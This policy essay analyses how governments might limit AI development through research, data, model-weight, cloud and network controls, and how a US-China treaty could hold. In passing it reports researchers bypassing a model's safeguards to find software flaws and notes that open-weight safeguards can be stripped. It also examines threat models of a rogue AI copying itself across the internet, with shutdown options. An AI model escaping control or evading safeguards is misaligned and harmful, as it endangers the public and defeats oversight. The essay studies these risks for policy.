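US export controls on encryption are not a very encouraging precedent for restricting AI algorithms. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code as a printed book, which the export rules did not cover and which anyone abroad could scan. The government moved commercial encryption to a milder set of export rules in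 1996 and lifted most of the remaining limits in 2000.

The rules did affect companies that had something to lose, and for years American firms sold deliberately weakened versions of their software overseas. The law slowed ordinary commerce but did not keep the knowledge from people who wanted it. A similar result for AI would have some value, because most frontier research happens inside large companies. But a single published method could undo much of the benefit, and no government could withdraw it.

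In some ways AI research should be easier to control than encryption was. Anyone with a home computer could use PGP immediately, whereas a better training algorithm is of limited use without many chips. The encryption rules also restricted only exports, so Americans could keep improving the software at home and foreigners could write their own. A treaty that included nearly all the leading countries would block both. Its main purpose would also be to prevent discoveries, which may be easier than containing them afterwards.

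In other ways, restricting AI research should be harder than restricting encryption. The encryption rules applied to a fairly well-defined kind of product, while restricted AI research is a loosely defined category within a field used in most of science and industry. The encryption rules also gave way to commercial pressure when the internet economy was still small. AI companies are already far larger, and a research ban would have to withstand their lobbying for much longer.

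### Freedom of speech and inquiry

Encryption also raised a constitutional question that American courts never settled. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel held that its source code was protected speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing.

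Nuclear secrecy has a similar gap. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", even if a private citizen works it out without government documents. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A judge blocked the article, but the government dropped the case once similar information had appeared elsewhere. As Scher and colleagues note, the Supreme Court therefore never ruled on whether the doctrine violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

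A ban on publishing AI research would be harder to defend than the one on bomb designs. American courts are most hostile to orders that block publication in advance. The government would have to justify such orders for thousands of papers on general methods whose danger is indirect and disputed. A treaty would not solve this, because the Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that international agreements cannot override constitutional rights. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights also requires scientific research to be "free of constraint", although it permits proportionate limits.

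Governments have more freedom to restrict what scientists do than what they say. A law against running certain experiments on AI chips would regulate conduct, much as safety rules do in biology laboratories, and governments can generally choose which research to fund. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, since most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law. In the United States, starting with funding and experiments would probably be wiser. But scientists could still publish theoretical ideas, which anyone with a small unmonitored cluster could test.

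China's government has much more power to suppress publication than the US government does, so the two main parties could end up with unequal obligations. If an American court struck down the publication ban, Chinese officials would still have to censor research that Americans could publish and Chinese laboratories could read.

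## Controlling data and trained models

Developers also need training data. A finished model is an ingredient too, because others can run it, train it further or use it to produce more data.

### What a rule on training data could forbid

A worldwide rule could ban developers from collecting text from the web, training on particular dangerous material, training on the output of other models, or using better methods of preparing data. Few proposals would restrict data in any of these ways to prevent AGI. Cohen, a law professor, finds in *Public Utility for What?* (2026) that AI policy in the United States and Europe deals mainly with models and their uses, and much less with the datasets behind them. Cohen wants more attention to data because models produce falsehoods and antisocial content, not because people might lose control of them. Miotti's call in *Persuasion* for a ban on superintelligence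 relies on tracking chips and data centres and contains no rule on data.

Scher suggests that an agreement could limit the share of AI-generated text in training data, specify which models may generate it, or restrict the subjects the data covers. Developers would also have to keep their most valuable data secret, including sets of automatically scored tasks used to train models.

A ban on collecting web text would come too late to matter much. In 2024 Hugging Face published FineWeb, a cleaned collection of about 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), which fits on two large hard drives. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a fixed amount of compute gives the best model at roughly 20 tokens per weight. At the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, that model would have about 91 billion weights and train on 1.8 trillion tokens, about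 an eighth of FineWeb. Developers often use more data than this, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the ratio of tokens to weights in recent models at 20 times the 2022 figure. At that ratio, a run at the limit would need a little over half of FineWeb.

Limits on specific dangerous material are more practical, and they have gone furthest in biology. In early 2026, biosecurity researchers proposed in *Science* that governments sort biological data into five security levels, similar to laboratory safety levels. Most data would stay open, and the strictest rules would cover the small share that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads between people.

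Some developers already leave such data out. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants. Other researchers trained the published model further on sequences from 110 viruses that infect humans. This improved its predictions of unfamiliar viral sequences, but it was still only somewhat better than chance at identifying coronavirus mutations that evade immunity.

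Filtering seems to work better for language models. In a 2025 study, researchers at EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) removed text about biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models gained little of the missing knowledge even after further training on up to 300 million tokens of such text. They could still use the information if someone supplied it in a question, so filtering doesn't help much against a user with a search engine.

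All of this guards against a particular kind of weapon. Nobody has a similar list of texts that would enable an AI to escape human control, since the relevant abilities, such as programming and persuasion, come from ordinary writing. The closest equivalent is Scher's 5% cap on computer code in training data. In a training run with 1.8 trillion tokens, the cap would still allow 90 billion tokens of code, about as much as OpenAI used in 2021 to turn GPT-3 into Codex, an early programming model. Codex was weak by today's standards, so the cap might limit how well a model programs, but it would not stop the model from learning to program.

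### Data that models produce

A limit on AI-generated data would be hard to enforce. The draft treaty leaves existing models in use, so developers could keep producing new text with them. Scher suggests that inspectors check training data with detectors for AI-written text, but rewriting the text often defeats them. Much of the recent web is AI-written, so an honest developer might exceed a strict limit by accident.

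Companies already fight over distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* reports that in late July 2026 the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling models illicitly, and hinted at sanctions or a ban on American firms using Chinese models. By that weekend, 235 companies had signed an open letter against restricting open models. Model companies complain that distillers break their terms of service, but they avoid claiming copyright infringement because the law is unclear. A distiller who opens many accounts and asks ordinary questions is also difficult to catch.

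Better data preparation, which may account for most of the recent gains in efficiency, would be hard to restrict too. A program that removes duplicates and badly written pages is ordinary software, and it becomes an advance in AI only if models learn faster from the remaining data. Scher accepts that an agreement may struggle to define such improvements. Inspectors would also need to confirm that the data they saw was the data the developer used. Choi and colleagues proposed ways to check this in 2023, but Scher says these methods need more research.

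Governments would start out knowing little about current data practices. Mozilla counted 16 notable open model releases by September 2026, and none fully disclosed how its training data was put together (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

Data is so easy to copy that it lacks most of what makes chips controllable. According to Cohen, though, a few internet platforms gather enormous private datasets through software they give to app developers, and governments could regulate those platforms much as they could regulate chipmakers. That would do little to prevent AGI as long as public text is enough for a forbidden training run. Data rules seem most useful inside supervised runs, where inspectors would already be checking the code against a list of approved techniques.

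### Whether one data law could cover the world

Copyright law offers some hope for uniform rules. About 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention, which sets minimum standards for protecting authors. But the convention lets each country make exceptions, and the main AI powers treat training data differently.

A 2019 European Union directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the owner has opted out. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to respect those opt-outs and publish a summary of their training data. American courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use". In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

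China requires AI developers to use lawful sources of training data and respect intellectual property. Under its standard for public AI services, developers should also reject a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful, a category that includes incitement to overthrow the state. This is a loose precedent for Scher's percentage cap, but an unattractive one because it uses a data rule to censor political content.

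Privacy and security laws would hinder inspections. The draft treaty needs American and Chinese inspectors to examine training data. China's Data Security Law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign law-enforcement bodies without official approval, and since April 2025 an American rule has restricted Chinese access to large collections of Americans' sensitive personal data. The EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States, even though the two are allies. A treaty could include exemptions, but governments passed many of these laws because they distrust the kind of foreign access that inspectors would need.

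### Why prevention has to come before training

Once a dangerous model exists, it is much harder to control than the data used to train it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train, but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models total about one terabyte. A portable drive can hold that much, and a one-gigabit connection can transfer it in a little over two hours.

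If a government ordered a company to delete a dangerous model and the company obeyed, the government would still have to convince its rivals that no copy remained. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem. Developers normally spread copies of the weights across many chips during training and save further copies at intervals. Even tamper-proof records of these copies would not be enough, because someone might reconstruct the weights from physical traces of the computation, such as a chip's power use. The developer, with the best access to the machines, would have the best chance of doing this. Someone might also have moved a copy off-site before monitoring began.

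Barnett therefore thinks that creating such a model should at least trigger monitoring of the developer's inference and continued surveillance for leaks. Barnett defines a dangerous model broadly, to include systems that could help build a catastrophic AI or be modified into one. Under that definition, governments would have to stop a training run well before the model could cause a catastrophe by itself.

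The larger a leaked model is, the fewer people could run it. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, takes up about 1.56 terabytes and needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Mozilla says most people who have the model can't run it. The draft treaty limits an unmonitored cluster to 1.28 terabytes of memory, so Kimi K3 in its published form would not quite fit on one.

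The memory limit happens to offer some protection, but it is weak. An owner could compress the weights further and accept somewhat worse answers, or use a smaller model. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models from at most a year earlier.

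Companies may not be able to keep unpublished weights secret either. Scher doubts that their security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

### How far open-weight models lag

In late 2026 the best open-weight models were roughly two to eight months behind the best closed ones, depending on the measure. Epoch AI found in May that the gap had averaged four months since January on its general index of ability. Mozilla calculated a gap of 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures the time from when a closed model reached a given score to the release of an open model that matched it. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* puts most of these lags at two to six months, but only 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the top open model on Raschka's list on December 3.

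CAISI, the American government's testing centre, gave the largest estimate of the gap. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier.

The gap in hacking ability seems somewhat wider. UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Epoch AI's estimate in October was six to seven months. All these comparisons use released models, so the gap to the strongest unreleased models is presumably larger.

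A model several months behind the frontier can still do harm. Epoch AI used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to study Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. UK AISI points out that anyone with the weights can remove a model's safeguards and run it where nobody can monitor it. Some open models have few safeguards in the first place. When the non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

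The lag also gives a rough deadline for a treaty, because nobody can withdraw a model once it is published. If open models follow four to eight months behind the mid-July Anthropic models that worried METR, the public could download similarly capable models between mid-November 2026 and mid-March 2027. This estimate is crude because an open model can match another model's average score without matching its research ability.

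### Rules for publishing weights

Governments could regulate publication without banning it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of openness, in which how widely a developer may release each model would depend on a risk assessment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants an American-led body to test frontier models from any country, open or closed, before release. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, testing would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition for entering the American market. Hassabis warned in July 2026 that open models beyond any government's control could pose grave biological and nuclear threats within 18 months.

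Restricting market access is a weak way to control models whose weights are free to download. A Chinese developer that failed the test could still publish its weights, and Americans could still download them. The testers would also have to judge how other people might later modify the model, which is harder than testing the model as it stands.

Scher cites a precedent for multilateral export controls on software. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group of about 40 countries that does not include China, added "intrusion software" to their control list. Security researchers protested that the rule would obstruct their defensive work, and the members narrowed it in 2017.

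Cybersecurity defenders have a similar complaint about limits on open models. During a cyberattack, Hugging Face tried to use closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so the company used an open-weight GLM model, @IT reports. This is a good reason to keep models of today's ability available. It is a weaker reason to do the same with a model that could help build a superintelligence, because one reckless user might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

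### The order against Anthropic

On June 9, 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that it had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that exporting the models or transferring them within the country would require a licence.

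A person close to Anthropic told The Irish Times that the company had 90 minutes to comply (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. An official told Axios that the administration had already asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

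Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, and all eight other models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, though it says that CAISI also tested the safeguards and found them very strong.

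The government did not publish its order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that the most likely basis is a 2018 law that allows the Commerce Department to tell a company by private letter that it needs an export licence. The department had often used such letters for chip sales to China. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. In 2025 the department had announced that it would drop a broader Biden administration rule, which would have controlled the weights of the largest closed models but exempted published weights.

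The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but interfered more often with ordinary programming. It promised officials expanded early access to some future models. Axios reports that OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted because it hoped to avoid a similar order.

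A state clearly has great power over a model that one domestic company holds. The American government used one letter, without inspectors or a new law, to cut off a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. But the order only stopped people from using the model. Anthropic still had the weights, which is why it could restore service quickly. The order also depended on the company being willing to obey.

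No government could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7 from use once people had downloaded its weights. Even if Beijing had ordered Moonshot AI to withdraw it, the company could only have removed the download page and closed its own service. Everyone who already had the weights could have kept using them.

*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) argued, while the order was still in force, that freely available models had made the dispute irrelevant. This seems right for the flaws in Amazon's report but less convincing for the most advanced hacking, because *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found in July that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest closed models. Restricting a closed model can therefore delay wide access to its abilities by some months. To delay it longer, governments would have to stop open-weight developers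 from training models that catch up.

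## Controlling networks and cloud services

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone because people used the model over a network. Companies also rent AI chips over networks, and data centres can use networks to train a model together. A worldwide regime would therefore have cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs. Network operators would look for traffic that suggests training across several sites, and in an emergency governments would order them to cut connections to stop an AI that was copying itself between computers.

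### Checking cloud customers

A cloud company knows who pays, how many chips each customer rents and for how long, so it can work out the most computation a customer could have done. For example, a thousand H100s running at half speed for 23 days reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where the draft treaty's ban begins. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, a common price in 2025, that costs $1.1 million to $1.7 million, so a company that checked only its largest customers would miss this one. The bill doesn't show whether the chips were training a model or running one.

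Barnett wants governments to limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them towards cloud services, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres. Scher and colleagues would deny chips to countries outside the treaty but let people there rent chips that inspectors would already be monitoring in member countries. Members could later withdraw access to both these chips and AI models.

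The existing rules are patchy. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement a year later. As of January 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips over the internet that US export controls barred them from buying. That month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the controls to chips that foreigners use remotely.

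The European Union's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached or will reach 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, but it does not require cloud companies to check the figure. China has required network operators to verify users' identities since 2017, and its cloud companies ask for an identity document or a business licence. Chinese developers must also register chatbots they offer to the public, regardless of the amount of training. China has the strictest identity checks and the EU has the clearest reporting duty, but neither they nor the United States have a general rule requiring cloud companies to report training runs above a certain size.

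Banks have been checking customers' identities for much longer than cloud providers, with discouraging results. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Checks by cloud providers should work better, because five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity and a large training run is harder to disguise than a payment. The smaller companies that resell capacity are the likely weak point, as they have been in chip smuggling.

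Governments would also need the checks in place before a crisis, or companies might have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did.

### The bandwidth and memory limits

A developer without access to a large data centre might try to train a model on many small clusters at once. The draft treaty counts such clusters as one, but inspectors would have trouble detecting that the clusters were working together. It therefore sets limits of 25 gigabits a second and 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which inspectors can check without knowing what the chips are computing.

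The bandwidth limit is too high to affect ordinary internet users but would still slow training, because machines training a model together normally exchange adjustments for every weight after each batch of data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way over home connections that upload 60 megabits a second, and about 13 years at 25 gigabits a second.

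The memory limit makes a forbidden training run somewhat less efficient but doesn't rule one out. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site at the limit could hold a model with roughly 80 billion weights. The most efficient model for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP has about 91 billion.

Newer methods have made bandwidth less of a limit. Each site trains by itself for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of its changes. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that they compressed these summaries more than 146-fold. If traffic fell a hundredfold, the 13 years of communication would shrink to about seven weeks.

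These methods make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and estimates that 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as a single data centre for the same result. The extra computation requires more chips or more time, which makes the training run easier for regulators to discover.

The draft treaty's ban on research into distributed training would come late, because much of the work is already public. Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers, and Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups are still publishing.

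### How far distributed training has come

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train a model together over the internet. The companies are far ahead. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights on about 3,000 GPUs split between two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it achieved at a single site. *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres, although Epoch AI, which published it, expects developers to build multi-gigawatt data centres first.

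Training of this kind should not defeat a treaty, since each site would be large enough to detect from satellite images and power records. But inspectors would have to add up the computing done at all the sites, some of which might be in different countries.

Internet communities use far less computation. The table compares some of their runs with the draft treaty's ban and with Grok 4. The figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B use the usual approximation, six times the number of weights times the number of tokens.

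| Model | Weights | Training FLOP | Compared with the 10²⁴ ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 6% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 29% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | 3% |
| Grok 4 (data centre) | Not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 times |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. Anyone with suitable chips could join, and an automatic scoring system chose which contributions to use. The model did about as well on standard tests as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, so it was years behind the frontier. 0G Labs (2026), which is developing a rival network, says in a press release that it trained a larger model, with 107 billion weights, in July 2025. But the company bases its claim to the record on that number, which does not measure how much training the model received.

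*Agora* (2026) describes the Pluralis run, which the organisers opened to the public and completed in 40 days in May and June 2026. Eighteen H100s in one room, running at half speed, could have done the same computation in that time. A cluster of that size is just above the threshold at which the draft treaty would require monitoring.

By Epoch AI's count, the computation used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely to happen within the decade, mainly because the organisers would struggle to gather enough chips. It estimates that these networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, based on the largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, and on the money invested in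 Bitcoin mining.

Regulators should worry more about how close internet training is to their own limit than about how close it is to the frontier. Scher and colleagues would set the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, and Covenant-72B used nearly half of that. If the record grows 20-fold a year, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP within three months and Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ in about two and a half years. The trend may not hold, but a network as fast as Folding@home at its peak could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in five days, if its computers were suited to training. Epoch AI concludes that internet training sets a minimum size for the models that governments can regulate through large data centres, and a strict limit could fall below that minimum.

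### Watching the traffic

Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for patterns of data transfer that indicate distributed training, but warns that competent adversaries might defeat this. If they did, governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, which would make the search for chips more intrusive, or leave the problem to intelligence agencies.

A provider can usually see how much data a customer sends, when and to whom, but encryption hides the content. Participants in the Covenant-72B run repeatedly sent summaries of about two gigabytes each, roughly the size of an hour of high-definition video, which might make them detectable. But the world has around 1.5 billion fixed broadband connections. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them, investigators would have to rule out 15,000 innocent customers. By comparison, Covenant-72B had about 70 contributors,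 according to 0G Labs.

Other evidence would have exposed that run more easily. Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together equal about 18 H100s and have more memory than the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, so every participant would have broken the treaty's chip rules before sending any data. The participants also exchanged their summaries through storage at one American company, Cloudflare, which a government could have ordered to stop hosting them. For now, traffic monitoring looks like a supplement to finding the chips. It would matter more if people could do useful training on much smaller machines.

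### Cutting connections in an emergency

If prevention failed, a capable AI might spread across the internet and coordinate its copies there. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examines what the United States could then do alone at short notice. Vermeer assumes the AI is already spreading worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat, and considers only responses with global reach.

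The internet has no central off switch. The United States might find it easiest to attack the domain name system, which translates names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, nine of them headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Disrupting the routes that data takes would require control of nearly all the main backbone companies, most of which are probably foreign.

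Physically disconnecting networks is even harder. Networks connect to one another at more than 1,000 exchange points, and over 600 undersea cables are in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but data could still travel over private links and satellites.

All of this would do great harm, because banks, industrial control systems, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces depend on the internet. A shutdown would only contain the AI, so people would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise that work without the internet.

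Vermeer also considers detonating nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. Barnett adds that some data centres have special shielding. The pulse could cripple the power grid that people would need in order to respond, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike.

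The remaining option is to release specialised AI programs that compete with the rogue AI for computers or hunt it down. Vermeer considers this more promising but highly speculative, because a program strong enough to win might also escape control.

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to work reliably, that this makes prevention even more important, and that governments should plan a joint response before any crisis. This seems right for the hardest case, an AI that has already spread everywhere, but governments would have a much better chance if they acted earlier. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, were still running on OpenAI's computers, and disconnecting one company's data centres is a far smaller task than disconnecting networks worldwide.

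A model that needs eight of the most advanced chips cannot run on a home computer, so governments might contain much of the danger by isolating data centres while leaving households connected. They could agree in advance which sites to isolate, who would give the order and how hospitals and banks would keep working.

A determined government can disconnect its own country quickly. In January 2011, during mass protests, Egypt ordered its internet providers to shut down, and most of the country's connections to the rest of the world disappeared within hours. The OECD estimated that the shutdown, which lasted about five days, cost at least $90 million. One provider, Noor, kept working for several days after the others had stopped. A single open route like this might be enough for an AI to get out, even though it mattered little to a government trying to disrupt protests.

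### Lessons from internet governance

The system of internet names and addresses shows that worldwide technical coordination is possible. ICANN, a non-profit in California, manages the master list of top-level domains, such as .com and .cn, and coordinates the supply of numerical addresses to five regional registries. Networks in rival countries, including China, Russia and Iran, use this system.

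ICANN's bylaws forbid it to regulate what people publish or what services they offer. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's domains. ICANN refused within days, saying its job was to keep the internet working, not to punish anyone. If it had agreed, other governments would have had a strong reason to build separate domain name systems. A Russian law passed in 2019 already provided for a national one.

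ICANN needs little power because a network that used a conflicting list of names would mostly hurt itself by losing contact with other networks. A limit on AI training creates the opposite incentive, since a country that broke it while others obeyed might gain a large advantage. ICANN's success therefore suggests that rivals could share a register of AI chips, each with a unique number, but it is little evidence of whether they would obey a limit on using them.

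Rules on content are much less uniform. Germany punishes Holocaust denial, which American law protects as speech. In 2019 the EU's highest court held that European law did not require Google to remove search results worldwide when someone in Europe exercised the "right to be forgotten". These disagreements are about what people should be allowed to say, and governments might find it easier to agree about an AI that threatened them all. Most countries do outlaw sexual images of children, but those images still circulate, so even near-universal agreement on a law doesn't ensure compliance.

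China shows how much one state can do within its borders. State-owned companies run its international connections, and its filters block Google, Facebook, YouTube and Wikipedia. Some people get round the filters with virtual private networks, but the filters can still serve the government's purpose because many people don't try. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet and followed them for 18 months, and nearly half never used it.

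A ban on dangerous AI would have to stop a few skilled and determined groups, who are the most likely to get past a filter, so it could not rely on most people's lack of interest. Commercial needs also limit how much a government can block. In January 2013 China cut off GitHub, a site for sharing code, and restored it within days after programmers complained. AI developers around the world use such sites to exchange code and models.

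National filtering might work better against distributed training than against the spread of a finished model. A model's file has to get past the filter only once, whereas a training run has to keep exchanging data for weeks, and the authorities could disrupt it at any point. But a filter on international connections would miss a run whose participants were all in one country.

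## Getting rival states to agree

Governments can count chips and filter networks only within their own borders, so a worldwide limit depends on agreement between rival states. The most important of these are the United States and China, which together host about four-fifths of the world's AI computing capacity.

Scher and colleagues describe the AI race as a collective action problem in which developers who fear the result keep going because they expect others to. An example with invented numbers shows when two governments could escape this problem.

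### When restraint beats racing

Suppose two equally capable countries can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. The winner of the race gains 10 points and the loser loses 10. If either country races, there is some chance of a catastrophe in which each country loses 100 points. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss average to zero and each country is left with only the risk of catastrophe.

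| What the countries do | 20% chance of catastrophe | 5% chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 each | 0 each |
| One races alone | −10 for the racer, −30 for the other | +5 for the racer, −15 for the other |
| Both race | −20 each | −5 each |

At a 20% risk, a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too, because racing would lower its payoff from 0 to −10. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because holding back would lower its payoff from −20 to −30. Either outcome can last, and which one the countries reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

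At a 5% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get −5, although both would have preferred a deal. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise won't solve it because each country would gain by breaking its word.

The change comes at a risk of 10%, where the expected damage from a catastrophe equals the value of winning. That figure depends on the invented numbers. A government that considered a catastrophe 100 times as bad as losing the race, instead of ten times, would want to hold back at any risk above 1%.

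Fear of cheating can wreck a deal even when the risk is high. Racing always leaves a country 10 points better off against its rival, but it adds to the danger only if the rival isn't already racing. If r is the probability that the rival is secretly racing and p is the risk of catastrophe, holding back is the better choice as long as

(1 − r) × p × 100 > 10

At a 20% risk of catastrophe, a country should keep to the deal unless it thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above 50%. At a 12% risk, that threshold falls to about 17%. Good inspection therefore matters most to governments that consider the danger serious but not extreme.

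A country may also refuse a deal because it believes it has a decisive lead. If it is sure to win, racing earns it 10 points minus the expected damage, whether or not its rival races. At a 5% risk of catastrophe, that comes to +5, compared with 0 from a deal, so even perfect inspection would not persuade it to sign. At a 20% risk, it would still prefer the deal.

President Trump seems to believe that the United States will win the AI race and that the danger is small. In September 2026 he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most published estimates of the lead are shorter, at around six to eight months. But a president who holds both beliefs has no reason to accept a mutual limit, however well inspectors could check it.

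The example assumes that a country racing alone takes the same risk as two countries racing each other. But a country that is a year ahead might use some of that time to work on safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" while also slowing down, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. This could reduce the danger if the leader did slow down. To Beijing, though, it looks like a proposal that China accept losing the race in return for a lower risk of catastrophe.

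### Deals without trust

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, thinks the cheating problem has no solution. He said on Fox News in September that China had "already rejected" slowing down and that, unlike in the nuclear standoff with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (Associated Press, *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026).

Shlomit Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international rules against money laundering. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) agrees that the two countries don't trust each other and that perfect verification is impossible, but argues that a deal needs neither. In Wagman's view, detection only has to be likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, that each country is better off keeping the deal than cheating.

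The table shows roughly what this would take. At a 5% risk, a country that cheats successfully gains 5 points. Suppose that, if its rival finds out in time, both go back to racing and the cheating country gets −5. Cheating is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 50%. If sanctions lowered the −5 to −20, the chance of discovery would have to be below 20%. Wagman therefore seems right that imperfect inspection can be enough.

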